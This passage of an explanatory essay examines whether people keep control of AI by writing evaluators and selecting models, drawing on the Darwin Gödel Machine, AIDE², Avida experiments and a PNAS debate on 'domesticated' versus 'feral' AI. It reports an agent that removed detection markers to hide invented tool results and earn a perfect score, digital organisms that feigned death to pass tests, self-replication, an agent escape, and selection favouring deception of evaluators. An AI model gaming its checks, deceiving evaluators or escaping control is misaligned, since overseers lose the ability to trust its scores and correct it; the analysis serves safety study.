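People do not decide all of the copying either. How much influence they lose as a result depends on both the share they decide and how strongly they select. In an example with invented numbers, half of a population is an aligned type, which behaves as people want, and half is a self-directed type, which does not. People decide a share h of the copying and give the aligned type 30 per cent more copies in that share. Market demand or other AI systems decide the rest, where the self-directed type gets 10 per cent more. The fitness of the aligned type is then 1 + 0.3h, and that of the self-directed type is 1 + 0.1(1 − h).

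The aligned type gains only if 0.3h is greater than 0.1(1 − h), or h > 0.25. After 20 generations, it makes up about 86 per cent of the population at h = 0.5 and about 24 per cent at h = 0.1. In this example, the trait people favour would still spread if they handed over two thirds of the copying decisions, but it would decline if they handed over four fifths.

The threshold depends on how strongly people select. If they give the aligned type a proportion *a* of extra copies, and the self-directed type gets a proportion *b* elsewhere, the aligned type gains when *h* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). The table shows the aligned share after 20 generations, with *b* fixed at 10 per cent.

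| Extra copies that people give the aligned type | h = 0.1 | h = 0.25 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| 30% | 24% | 50% | 86% |
| 100% | 55% | 95% | over 99% |

People who decide a tenth of the copying but double the aligned type's copies have slightly more influence than people who decide a quarter of it and increase those copies by 30 per cent. A reviewer who must approve every system, but approves nearly all of them, makes a very large share of the decisions and has almost no effect on the outcome.

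Most available figures on AI development, such as the 26 per cent of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August 2026, measure who does the work. They include little about how strongly people select among candidate models. A company could fairly easily publish measures of this, for example the proportion of candidates its reviewers reject and the traits on which rejected and approved models differ.

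### Writing the evaluator

Breeders have changed dogs and cattle enormously by choosing which animals would have offspring, without creating any of the mutations themselves. On this view, people can let AI write every variant and run every test and keep their influence, provided that they write the evaluator, because it affects every later choice. A test that takes a day to write may rank a million candidates. In the illustration above, a test that every system must pass before being copied could bring h close to 1, even if software does all the copying.

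This reply refutes the simple version of the argument, that people's influence shrinks in proportion to the work they do. But it holds only if AI keeps producing variants worth choosing and the evaluator scores what people actually want.

Harris's model bears on the first condition. People in the model have complete control over fitness, since they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but they don't control which descendants a program designs. Harris represents the possible programs as an endless branching tree and shows that fitness need not rise. In his simplest counterexample, each program designs only one successor, which is less fit than the program before it, so people have no better program to choose, however much they reward fitness.

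Selection is also limited in less extreme cases. Suppose that people decide all of the copying in the earlier illustration (h = 1), but that 5 per cent of the successors of aligned systems come out self-directed, and self-directed systems never produce aligned successors. The aligned share then settles at about 78 per cent. If more than about 23 per cent come out self-directed, the aligned type dies out. People could refuse to copy any self-directed system, but they would have to recognise those systems first, and 5 per cent of each new generation would still be self-directed.

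In Harris's model, the quality of a program's descendants matters more in the long run than the program's own score. He measures that quality with a lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation over a very long time. A program that does well today but designs poor successors eventually loses to one whose successors keep doing well.

Harris also finds that selection works as the evaluator's author would hope, with average fitness approaching the highest value within reach, if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which from then on only reproduces itself exactly. Locked copies preserve what a lineage has achieved, so a run of bad successors cannot destroy it. A developer can do something similar by storing old versions and going back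 to them when a new one disappoints.

A program can have high fitness without being good for people. Harris shows that expected benefit settles at the level that goes with maximum fitness, but only if no single program can do unlimited harm. If one bad system could cause a catastrophe, a high average benefit would not be enough to keep people safe. In his model, AI systems also can't communicate with each other or adapt their designs to what people do. Both abilities could make selection harder.

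### Searching faster for the wrong thing

The second condition, that the evaluator scores the right thing, matters more as AI gets better at searching. Lo and Zhao examine this with their model of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution. In the model, a lineage loses growth when its inherited probability f differs from the environment's p, and they call this loss growth regret. For small errors, growth regret rises with the square of the difference, so a lineage twice as far from the best behaviour loses about four times as much growth.

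In their numerical example, the best probability changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Reducing regret to 1 per cent of its initial value takes about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, because the rare lineage with the right behaviour must first outgrow the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, learners close a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and need about 22 generations. If agents also try one variant per generation, which can close up to half of the gap, they need about 6 generations. With ten variants per generation, they need about 4.

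With these numbers, learning beats Darwinian selection in the long run only if each generation closes more than about 8 per cent of the gap.

The agent in this model writes every variant and decides how many to try, while an external evaluator picks the best one. If the evaluator is right, the person who wrote it loses no influence by leaving all of the work to the agent. This supports the reply, but the model also makes the evaluator's task easy. Every variant moves towards the target and only the distance is random, so the bad successors in Harris's model cannot occur.

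Lo and Zhao then give the agent a wrong target, which guides its search and learning as well as the evaluator's choice. By the evaluator's measure, the lineage improves exactly as fast as it would with the right target, and trying more variants makes it improve even faster. But its true regret levels off above zero. Someone who looked only at the evaluator's scores would see steady progress and have no reason to intervene.

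Natural selection can eventually correct the population, since a lineage with the truly best behaviour still leaves more offspring. But its advantage is small if the evaluator's target is only slightly wrong. Small errors therefore do less harm than large ones while they last, but selection takes longer to remove them. Suppose the best probability is 0.60 and the target is 0.55. Lo and Zhao's formula then gives the correct lineage an advantage of about 0.5 per cent per generation. If it starts as one individual in 10,000, it will typically need about 1,800 generations to make up half of the population. With a target of 0.40, it would need only about 110.

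Two features of the model probably make this correction look more dependable than it would be in practice. First, the correction requires a lineage with the right behaviour to survive while the rest of the population approaches the wrong target. A company that keeps only its top-scoring systems would already have deleted that lineage. Second, Lo and Zhao use the behaviour that reproduces best in the environment to represent what people intend, but the two can differ. If customers prefer an assistant that flatters them, competition for customers will not correct an evaluator that rewards flattery.

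### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. The resulting system shows both how much an evaluator can achieve and how it can fail.

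Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a program around it. This first agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The second tool can edit a file only by replacing all of it. The language model's weights never change. Only the surrounding program evolves, including the agent's tools, its instructions and the order in which it works.

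Each round then goes as follows:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which suggests a new feature, and the parent writes that feature into its own code.
3. The resulting agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it usually attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a larger set.
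4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent in a run of about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system gave itself more precise editing tools and began attempting a problem several times, with a language model choosing the best attempt.

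The archive was important. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents, which fits Harris's point that a program's descendants can matter more than its own score. A version of the system that kept only its latest working agent did less well, as did a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. The archive also does part of the job of Harris's locked copies, because a bad modification does not erase the good ones.

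The improvements carried over to another benchmark and to other language models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. When the evolved agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used during its evolution, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent on the same model.

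People did very little of the varying and testing in these runs. They wrote the first agent, chose the benchmarks, set the rules of the archive and monitored the results, but nobody had to approve individual changes. The agents still became better at what the researchers chose to measure. This is good evidence for the reply, at least where people want something as easy to test as working code.

A separate run of 150 rounds went less well. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given very long inputs, it sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result, such as all tests passing, as ordinary text without running anything. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to evolve agents that did not do this. The agent's code inserted markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's text, the evaluator counted this as an imitated tool call.

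Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2. One agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the markers the evaluator looked for, so the model could still invent results without being detected. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the detection code from them. This kind of failure was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

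The comments in the modified code describe the change as a switch to a more structured way of recording tool use, and it may have looked like ordinary tidying. Whether or not the agent was trying to cheat, a rule that kept the highest score would have selected the broken detector over the better solution. Any descendant that kept the change would also get a misleading score. The researchers influenced which agent scored highest by writing the evaluator, but they did not get the trait they wanted.

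### Protecting the evaluator

The damage a flawed evaluator does depends on whether the programs it scores also write the next generation of programs. In a system such as AlphaEvolve, AI evolves programs to solve a given problem. A bad score may produce a bad program, but that program does not write the next variants. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that people still design most of the search procedure in systems of this kind. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program being scored does write the next variants, so a flaw that gets past the evaluator becomes part of the program that makes later changes.

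Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE², a newer system that also rewrites an AI agent's code but gives the evaluator more protection. An outer agent proposes a change to the code of an inner agent, which then works on a range of AI research tasks. The inner agent has a fixed budget, so it cannot improve its score just by using more resources. It sees one set of scores while it works. Under a fixed rule, the system keeps the change only if the new agent beats the best one so far on a second set of scores, which come from data the agent never sees.

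In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat Weco AI's agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was not among the tasks used for selection.

The researchers also checked whether selection had made the agents better at exploiting weak tests. They asked the agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, measured the gain in isolation, and then inserted the programs into real training runs to see how much of the gain remained. The original agent failed this check in 55 per cent of 38 cases and the final one in 32 per cent. Weco's own agent failed in 39 per cent. Nobody had selected for this trait, so selection with a well-protected evaluator may have improved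 behaviour that the evaluator did not measure. However, the sample is small, the company was testing its own system, and the researchers do not know which rewrites made the difference.

One of the changes in the final agent was a patch that affected the evaluation itself. The scoring script for one task counted every test as a failure if a single test crashed, and the patch prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the evaluation when it could have exploited it. But if an agent's code can stop a scoring script from crashing, it may also be able to interfere with the script in harmful ways. The hidden scores were better protected than the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the protection was apparently incomplete.

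People also understood the evolved agents less well than an agent they had designed themselves. Srikanth and colleagues describe them as complex and hard to interpret, and cannot tell which parts drive their performance. One rule in the final agent was supposed to stop it from picking solutions that had scored well by luck, and a person reading the code might well have assumed that it worked. When the researchers replayed the rule on earlier runs, they found that it had never changed a choice.

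### When people are the evaluator

One could avoid gamed tests by letting people judge the systems directly. Harris warns against relying on this. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness, on top of what it gains from real capability, evolution selects for both. The Price equation shows why. Suppose that fitness is w = c + d, where c is capability and d is successful deception. The selection term for deception then depends on

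Cov(w, d) = Var(d) + Cov(c, d).

The variance Var(d) is positive whenever systems differ in how well they deceive. Selection therefore increases deception unless the more deceptive systems are less capable by enough to cancel the effect. People can spread deception through their choices without wanting it or even knowing that it is happening.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. This would remove the advantage of fooling a human judge. But the check for invented tool use in the Darwin Gödel Machine was also objective, with no person involved in the scoring. An objective test is only as good as the match between what it measures and what people want, and that match is much weaker for honesty than for a program's speed. People may have to combine tests with their own judgement, and change both when they find a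 fault.

### Who can change the rules of selection?

The reply also assumes that humans keep control of the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues kept the rules for the archive and for choosing parents fixed, partly to save computing power, but they think a coding agent could in principle rewrite these rules, since they are also code. Some other systems already allow part of this. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which AI can edit the procedure that produces the modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents based on how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

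People can do less of the work and still control the evaluator. If an agent changes how it searches but a score that people wrote still determines what counts as success, their influence could survive almost intact. But AI might also write the score. Srikanth and colleagues cite research in which evaluators evolve together with the agents they assess. People would then have to judge the evaluators to keep even an indirect choice.

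Even an evaluator that humans control needs maintenance, and faster search leaves less time for it. AIDE² proposed about 12 rewrites a day, so a team that checked its evaluator once a month would let about 370 proposals through between checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached a perfect but misleading score after only two modifications in a line of descent. People who rely on the evaluator for their influence can stop writing variants, but they have to find and repair its faults before too many generations inherit the effects.

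## Can people control AI as breeders control animals?

For most of history, breeders knew nothing about genes and could judge an animal only by its looks and behaviour, yet they kept control of their sheep, cattle and dogs. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that AI developers are in a similar position, and that this position is fairly safe as long as people control AI's reproduction. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who drew the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, think the comparison fails because of what people want from AI. The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026.

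### How Darwinian is AI development?

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, responds to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection, that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and that competition will therefore produce AI systems that seek power. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the conditions, but object that the conditions are only a minimum and that processes that meet them can otherwise have little in common.

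They compare such processes using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Each dimension is a feature that a process can have to a greater or lesser degree, and typical evolution in the wild lies near one corner. Most computer viruses lie some way from that corner because they do not mutate, although some spread more than others. In the table below, the rows on copying, variation, inheritance and selection draw on Boudry and Friederich's discussion of AI. The other rows apply Godfrey-Smith's remaining dimensions to how companies build and sell models.

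| Dimension | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with a few errors | Almost perfect for copied weights, much looser from one version to the next |
| Variation | Many small changes, made without foresight | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them very large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals, through shared methods and published weights |
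| Effect of a small change | Usually small | Small for weights, but one wrong character can break a program |
| Specialised reproduction | Only some cells produce offspring | Stored weights produce copies, while running instances usually leave none |
| Reason for success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Its own traits, but also its maker's prices and reputation |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

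AI development differs greatly from Darwinian evolution in most respects, but that does not always make it safer. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers borrow freely from one another, because the lines of descent mix. But bacteria also take genes from unrelated lines, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that this lets them acquire antibiotic resistance without waiting for the right mutations. An AI system that could find and add the code it needed to survive would have the same advantage.

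Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the last row. People's foresight can guide both what varies and what survives, and they think the second matters more, since an intelligent selector can turn even random variation to a chosen purpose. (Harris's model of self-designing programs suggests a limit to this, because a selector can choose only among the variants that exist.)

### Why domestication makes animals docile

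Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard the house cat is only partly domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. Dogs are more clearly domesticated. People have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so aggression towards people lowered a dog's fitness, and many breeds became meek and obedient. This process involved variation, heredity and selection, as evolution in the wild does, but it favoured meekness instead of aggression.

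Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. They say his argument starts from a minimal sense that includes dog breeding, but his conclusions hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. In the wild, an animal that protects itself and gathers resources nearly always leaves more offspring, but an AI system that did the same might give its developer a reason to withdraw it. Companies still decide which systems to develop, approve and release, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to try to weed out any that seem selfish or deceitful.

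A domesticated system is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them in the same sense.

Competition might also push companies to select for the wrong traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite competition, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Pan Am, for instance, went bankrupt partly because of the settlements it paid after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor. It has far more uses, so it can fail in more ways, and even its makers do not understand how it works inside. But they see no reason why this would give selfish systems an advantage. Early breeders did not understand inheritance either, and sometimes had bad surprises, such as potato varieties that turned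 poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

### How AI could go feral

Animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control. For AI to go feral and evolve, systems would have to copy themselves without supervision, and the copies would have to differ in ways that they passed on. Some systems have copied themselves in easy tests, but the copies hardly varied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if both conditions held, systems that competed for many generations might seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

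They add that AI could escape human control without coming under blind selection, because a very intelligent system might plan its own evolution and would have little reason to leave it to chance. This supports their case against Hendrycks, since a system that plans need not favour selfish successors. But if the system chose its successors' traits by its own criteria, people would have no part in the selection, even though it would be deliberate.

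Boudry and Friederich also consider whether a system could work out what its selectors want and hide its real aims. They answer that such a system must already be selfish, so this cannot explain how selfishness first evolves. Deception could arise by natural selection only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

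### Parasites and organisms that played dead

Experiments with digital organisms give some reason to take the possibility seriously. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

The ecologist Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, is the best-known example. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, placed it in a simulated computer, and let the copies mutate and compete for memory and processing time. Before long, programs of about 45 instructions appeared that had lost the copying instructions and reproduced by using a neighbour's. Some of the longer programs then became resistant to these parasites. Others became hyperparasites, which captured a parasite's processing time and used it to copy themselves.

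Ray had not asked for any of what happened in Tierra, and none of the programs had a plan. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the PNAS paper from Szathmáry's institute, gives the rabies virus as a parallel from nature, because it manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts what Tierra shows about blind selection but notes that such programs run in closed test environments.

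*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes another case, which is closer to AI development because the experimenter was trying to prevent the outcome. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop organisms in a simulation called Avida from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system measured its speed of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they seemed dead in the test and were not deleted.

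Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms responded by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their reproduction. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking each lineage in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

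These organisms had no aims to hide, so the charge of circularity does not apply to them. Their deceptive behaviour built up through selection even though Ofria was selecting against fast reproduction the whole time, because his test only removed the organisms that failed it. Among those that passed, the fastest reproducers still left the most offspring. AI development is similar if a company rejects models that fail a safety test and then keeps the most capable of the rest. However, Avida goes through far more generations than any company has releases, and Ofria did find and fix the problem.

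### Selecting for intelligence

In their PNAS paper of April 2026, Müller and colleagues accept that AI is less dangerous while people control its reproduction, but they do not think that breeding AI is like breeding animals. Farmers selected for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect their power over the animal. People select AI for cognitive capacity, which closes "the very gap that enables human control".

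Breeders also selected for tameness, which made animals easier to control, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research acknowledges. But they never needed animals that could outwit them. Whether selecting for intelligence reduces control depends on how intelligence and controllability are related, and breeders have mathematical methods for analysing such relationships between traits.

The breeder's equation for a single trait is

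R = h²S.

S is the difference between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of the whole flock. The heritability h² is the proportion of that difference that the offspring inherit. (It is unrelated to the h in the earlier example, which is the share of copying that people decide.) R is the resulting change in the average. If the sheep in a flock weigh 60 kilograms on average, the farmer breeds from animals that average 70, and h² is 0.3, then the next generation will average about 63.

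Selection on one trait can also change another that the breeder ignores. Let C be the heritable covariance between capability and controllability, where controllability means how reliably people can correct a system or shut it down. C is negative if the more capable systems tend to be less controllable. In the two-trait form of the equation,

change in capability = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

change in controllability = Cβ₁ + V₂β₂.

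V₁ and V₂ are the heritable variances of capability and controllability. β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of selection on each, meaning how much a system's relative fitness rises when that trait increases by one unit and the other stays the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that C = −0.3, V₂ = 0.5 and β₁ = 1. If nobody selects for controllability, it falls by 0.3 in every generation, even though nobody wants it to. To keep it constant, people must select for it with strength β₂ = 0.6, which solves −0.3 + 0.5β₂ = 0.

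Keeping controllability constant also slows the growth of capability. If V₁ = 1, capability rises by 0.82 per generation instead of 1. The proportion lost is the square of the correlation between the two traits, so it is small when the correlation is weak and very large when it is strong.

| Covariance C | Change in controllability if nobody selects for it | Selection needed to stop it falling | Gain in capability that remains |
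|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.3 | None | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | None | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.28 |

The warning from Müller and colleagues therefore holds only if the covariance is negative and people select for controllability too weakly to offset it. Boudry and Friederich's example of farm animals belongs in the row for zero or the row above it.

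AI developers can change a trait directly through training, which traditional breeders could not do. In the example above, if safety training adds 0.3 to the controllability of every new version, controllability stays level without anyone selecting for it. In Price's equation, this improvement is part of the transmission term.

### What is the real correlation?

Neither side in the dispute gives an estimate. One difficulty is that controllability covers both whether a system does what people tell it to and whether they could stop it if it did not.

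More capable systems are probably harder to stop. In the tests at Fudan University, larger models were much better at copying themselves, and a system that can move to another machine is harder to switch off. The evidence about obedience is more mixed.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now easily beat the best grandmasters without having become harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its strength could hardly affect anyone's control over it. Companies build AI agents, by contrast, to write code and use other computers. An agent that gets better at this also becomes able to do more against its owner's wishes.

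Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has led companies to build better alignment tools, and that models now score better on tests of whether they behave as intended. This is encouraging, but it does not reveal the covariance between capability and controllability, because companies have been selecting and training for both. With C at −0.3 and selection of 0.8 on controllability, capability would rise by 0.76 per generation and controllability by 0.1. Both would improve even though selection for each slowed the other's improvement.

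A better test is to select for capability alone and see what happens to controllability. The AIDE² experiment came fairly close. It selected agents only for research performance, and they also seemed to exploit weak tests less often. This is a hint of a favourable correlation, though only for one narrow trait. A company could learn more by checking whether the most capable candidates it trains for each release are also the hardest to correct.

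### How near is the danger?

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that the uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the paper's view of how close it is "overstated". The journal published a reply in July 2026.

Much of the disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that modify themselves. The PNAS paper treats it as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people set the benchmarks, and that performance on them largely determines which agents have offspring. He is right about this system, where people also fixed the rules for choosing parents.

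In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to AI systems that have copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other machines, rather than defending the example. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes the move to an ecosystem scenario possible. They say that some of the copying happened "without explicit prompting", which could mislead, because the systems were instructed to replicate in the main tests the paper cites.

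*What Does AI Want?*, an essay on Boudry's website, continues the argument but does not discuss these tests. Readers commenting on the essay bring up an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. One reader sees the agents' use of many short-lived environments as replication, but temporary copies form a lineage only if they leave successors that inherit their changes. The incident is better evidence that people can temporarily lose control of a system even if they control its reproduction.

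A second letter to PNAS suggests a way to make the question easier to settle. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties:

- It can start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances.
- It can change them, for example by rewriting its own code.
- Rewards, benchmarks, users or the market favour some variants over others.
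- It has access to the outside world, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection. But its agents cannot start a new generation outside the researchers' program, and the experiment gave them no way to operate independently in the outside world. On this list, it is closer to feral than an ordinary chatbot is, but still far from it.

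### Who counts as a breeder?

Müller and colleagues also criticize Boudry and Friederich for assuming central control, arguing that selection on published weights looks more like ecology than animal breeding because so many outsiders can modify them. A developer may select for docility, but others can later select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters.

Boudry replies that domestication has usually happened without a common plan. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs for different traits, according to their own tastes. He argues that similar variety among the people who breed AI makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on selfishness. He adds that if someone breeds AI to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's wish for profit, as it did with cigarettes.

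That is a good reason not to call such selection blind. It offers less reassurance about control, because no single breeder decides the overall result, and many breeders may dislike it. Boudry also expects AI to go feral at some point, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose.

### Judging AI by its behaviour

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour. Behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

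Boudry answers that all breeders selected without understanding what was inside the organisms they bred until people could alter genes directly. His answer shows that such selection is possible, but does not deal with rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With a million uses a day, the failure would occur about ten times daily. A dog that behaves well for years and then bites someone does limited damage, so breeders could learn from it. Developers may not have that chance with an AI system that many people use for important work.

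The reply also mentions a trade-off between utility and controllability, which would make the problem worse. This is the two-trait argument, stated in a single phrase and without evidence. *What Does AI Want?* does not respond to it, so the chess example remains Boudry's only direct answer. The breeding comparison depends mostly on this point, and neither side has settled it.

### Is it really deception?

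Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, would give AI systems leverage over people. The systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

Boudry denies that current models deceive anyone in the biological sense. Genes for wings that mislead predators spread among moths because the deception works, but he argues that a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools people. The model learned from human writing, so it produces deceptive text where a person might, much as it can write declarations of love in a romantic story. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he adds that companies retrain models that behave this way, so deception probably lowers fitness.

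He is right that a misleading answer does not prove that a model has selfish aims, but traits can spread without aims, as they did in Avida. Harris's warning about human evaluators also applies here, since retraining works only against deception that someone has noticed.

Suppose that a test score is the sum of real controllability and skill at seeming controllable, and that the two have a covariance of −0.2 because less controllable systems are better at seeming safe. Under the breeder's equation, selection on the score in the earlier example must then have a strength of 1, instead of 0.6, to keep real controllability constant. If the covariance is −0.5, no amount of selection on that score can keep it constant.

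### Precaution

The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause the collapse of society, Müller and colleagues argue that people must prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible.

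Boudry objects that the precautionary principle tends to count the harm a new technology might do and ignore the harm of going without it. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. This is a fair objection to precaution in general, but the Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, which partly addresses it. Boudry also allows that a narrower rule against catastrophe might be sensible. He still doubts whether machine learning experts are the right people to predict what an AI system would want.

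They also disagree about the PNAS paper's question of whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry points out that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a line that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domesticated. The authors respond that he misread them. They meant that people already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. If so, people have more reason to stop AI from going feral at all. Boudry supports the authors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

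### If some systems escape

Both sides expect feral AI to be hard to remove, because any imperfect attempt favours the systems that evade it. Suppose that each round of a clean-up deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of those with a trait that helps them evade it. Copies with the trait are then ten times as likely to survive each round. If the survivors multiply enough between rounds to replace the losses, a variant that starts as one copy in a million will make up about half the population after six rounds.

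Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner. He reasons that defenders have lived with computer viruses for decades, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have obedient AI systems to help them hunt the feral ones. Most computer viruses do not mutate, however, which weakens that comparison. He also mentions an exception to the biological pattern: early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, which he attributes to humans having intelligence and technology that the animals lacked. He thinks people would avoid the animals' fate because feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. That would protect people only if the domesticated systems were at least as capable as the feral ones and still did what people asked.

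## Are companies, states and users free to choose which AI systems spread?

Boudry and Friederich are right that AI companies decide which systems to develop and release, but competition may limit their choices, because rivals may gain whenever one company chooses caution. A farmer who has complete control over his flock could face the same problem. If he breeds sheep only for gentleness, he may lose customers to neighbours who breed for wool and be unable to stay in business. Armies and the firms that buy AI face similar pressure.

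### How competition removes supervision

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, predicts selfish AI because he thinks natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. Even if some developers build unselfish systems, he expects selfish ones to outcompete them. But he thinks companies and states could in principle prevent this by agreeing to end the competition that drives it.

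The first premise depends on competition weakening human supervision. In one of his examples, a company uses AI to produce advertisements. Employees check its work carefully at first, but after months or years without having to correct it, the checks look like a waste of money and the company drops them. It then replaces its detailed instructions with a general request for a new campaign, and may give the system access to bank accounts and control over other AI systems. None of these steps has to be reckless, but a competitor that takes them sooner has lower costs, so companies that keep their supervisors fall behind.

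Competition also affects the limits that owners put on their systems. Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it will usually do better. This holds only while breaking the law is profitable, which depends on courts, insurers and customers as well as on AI.

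His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and language models acquired abilities that their makers had neither planned nor noticed before release. Developers clearly gave up some understanding in return for performance. However, Deep Blue was safe mainly because, like any chess program, it could do little. The comparison also gives little evidence about whether newer models behave worse than the ones they replaced.

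### The arms race

Hendrycks also imagines leaders at war who expect a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy, but certain defeat if they don't and the enemy does. Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may take the risk.

He does not model this example, but a simple model is easy to build. Suppose defeat does a country 1 unit of harm, and a loss of control on either side does both countries 2 units. If only one side gives its weapons autonomy and keeps control of them, it wins. Otherwise each side has an even chance of winning. The table shows the expected harm to one side.

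| | Enemy refrains | Enemy gives weapons autonomy |
|---|---|---|
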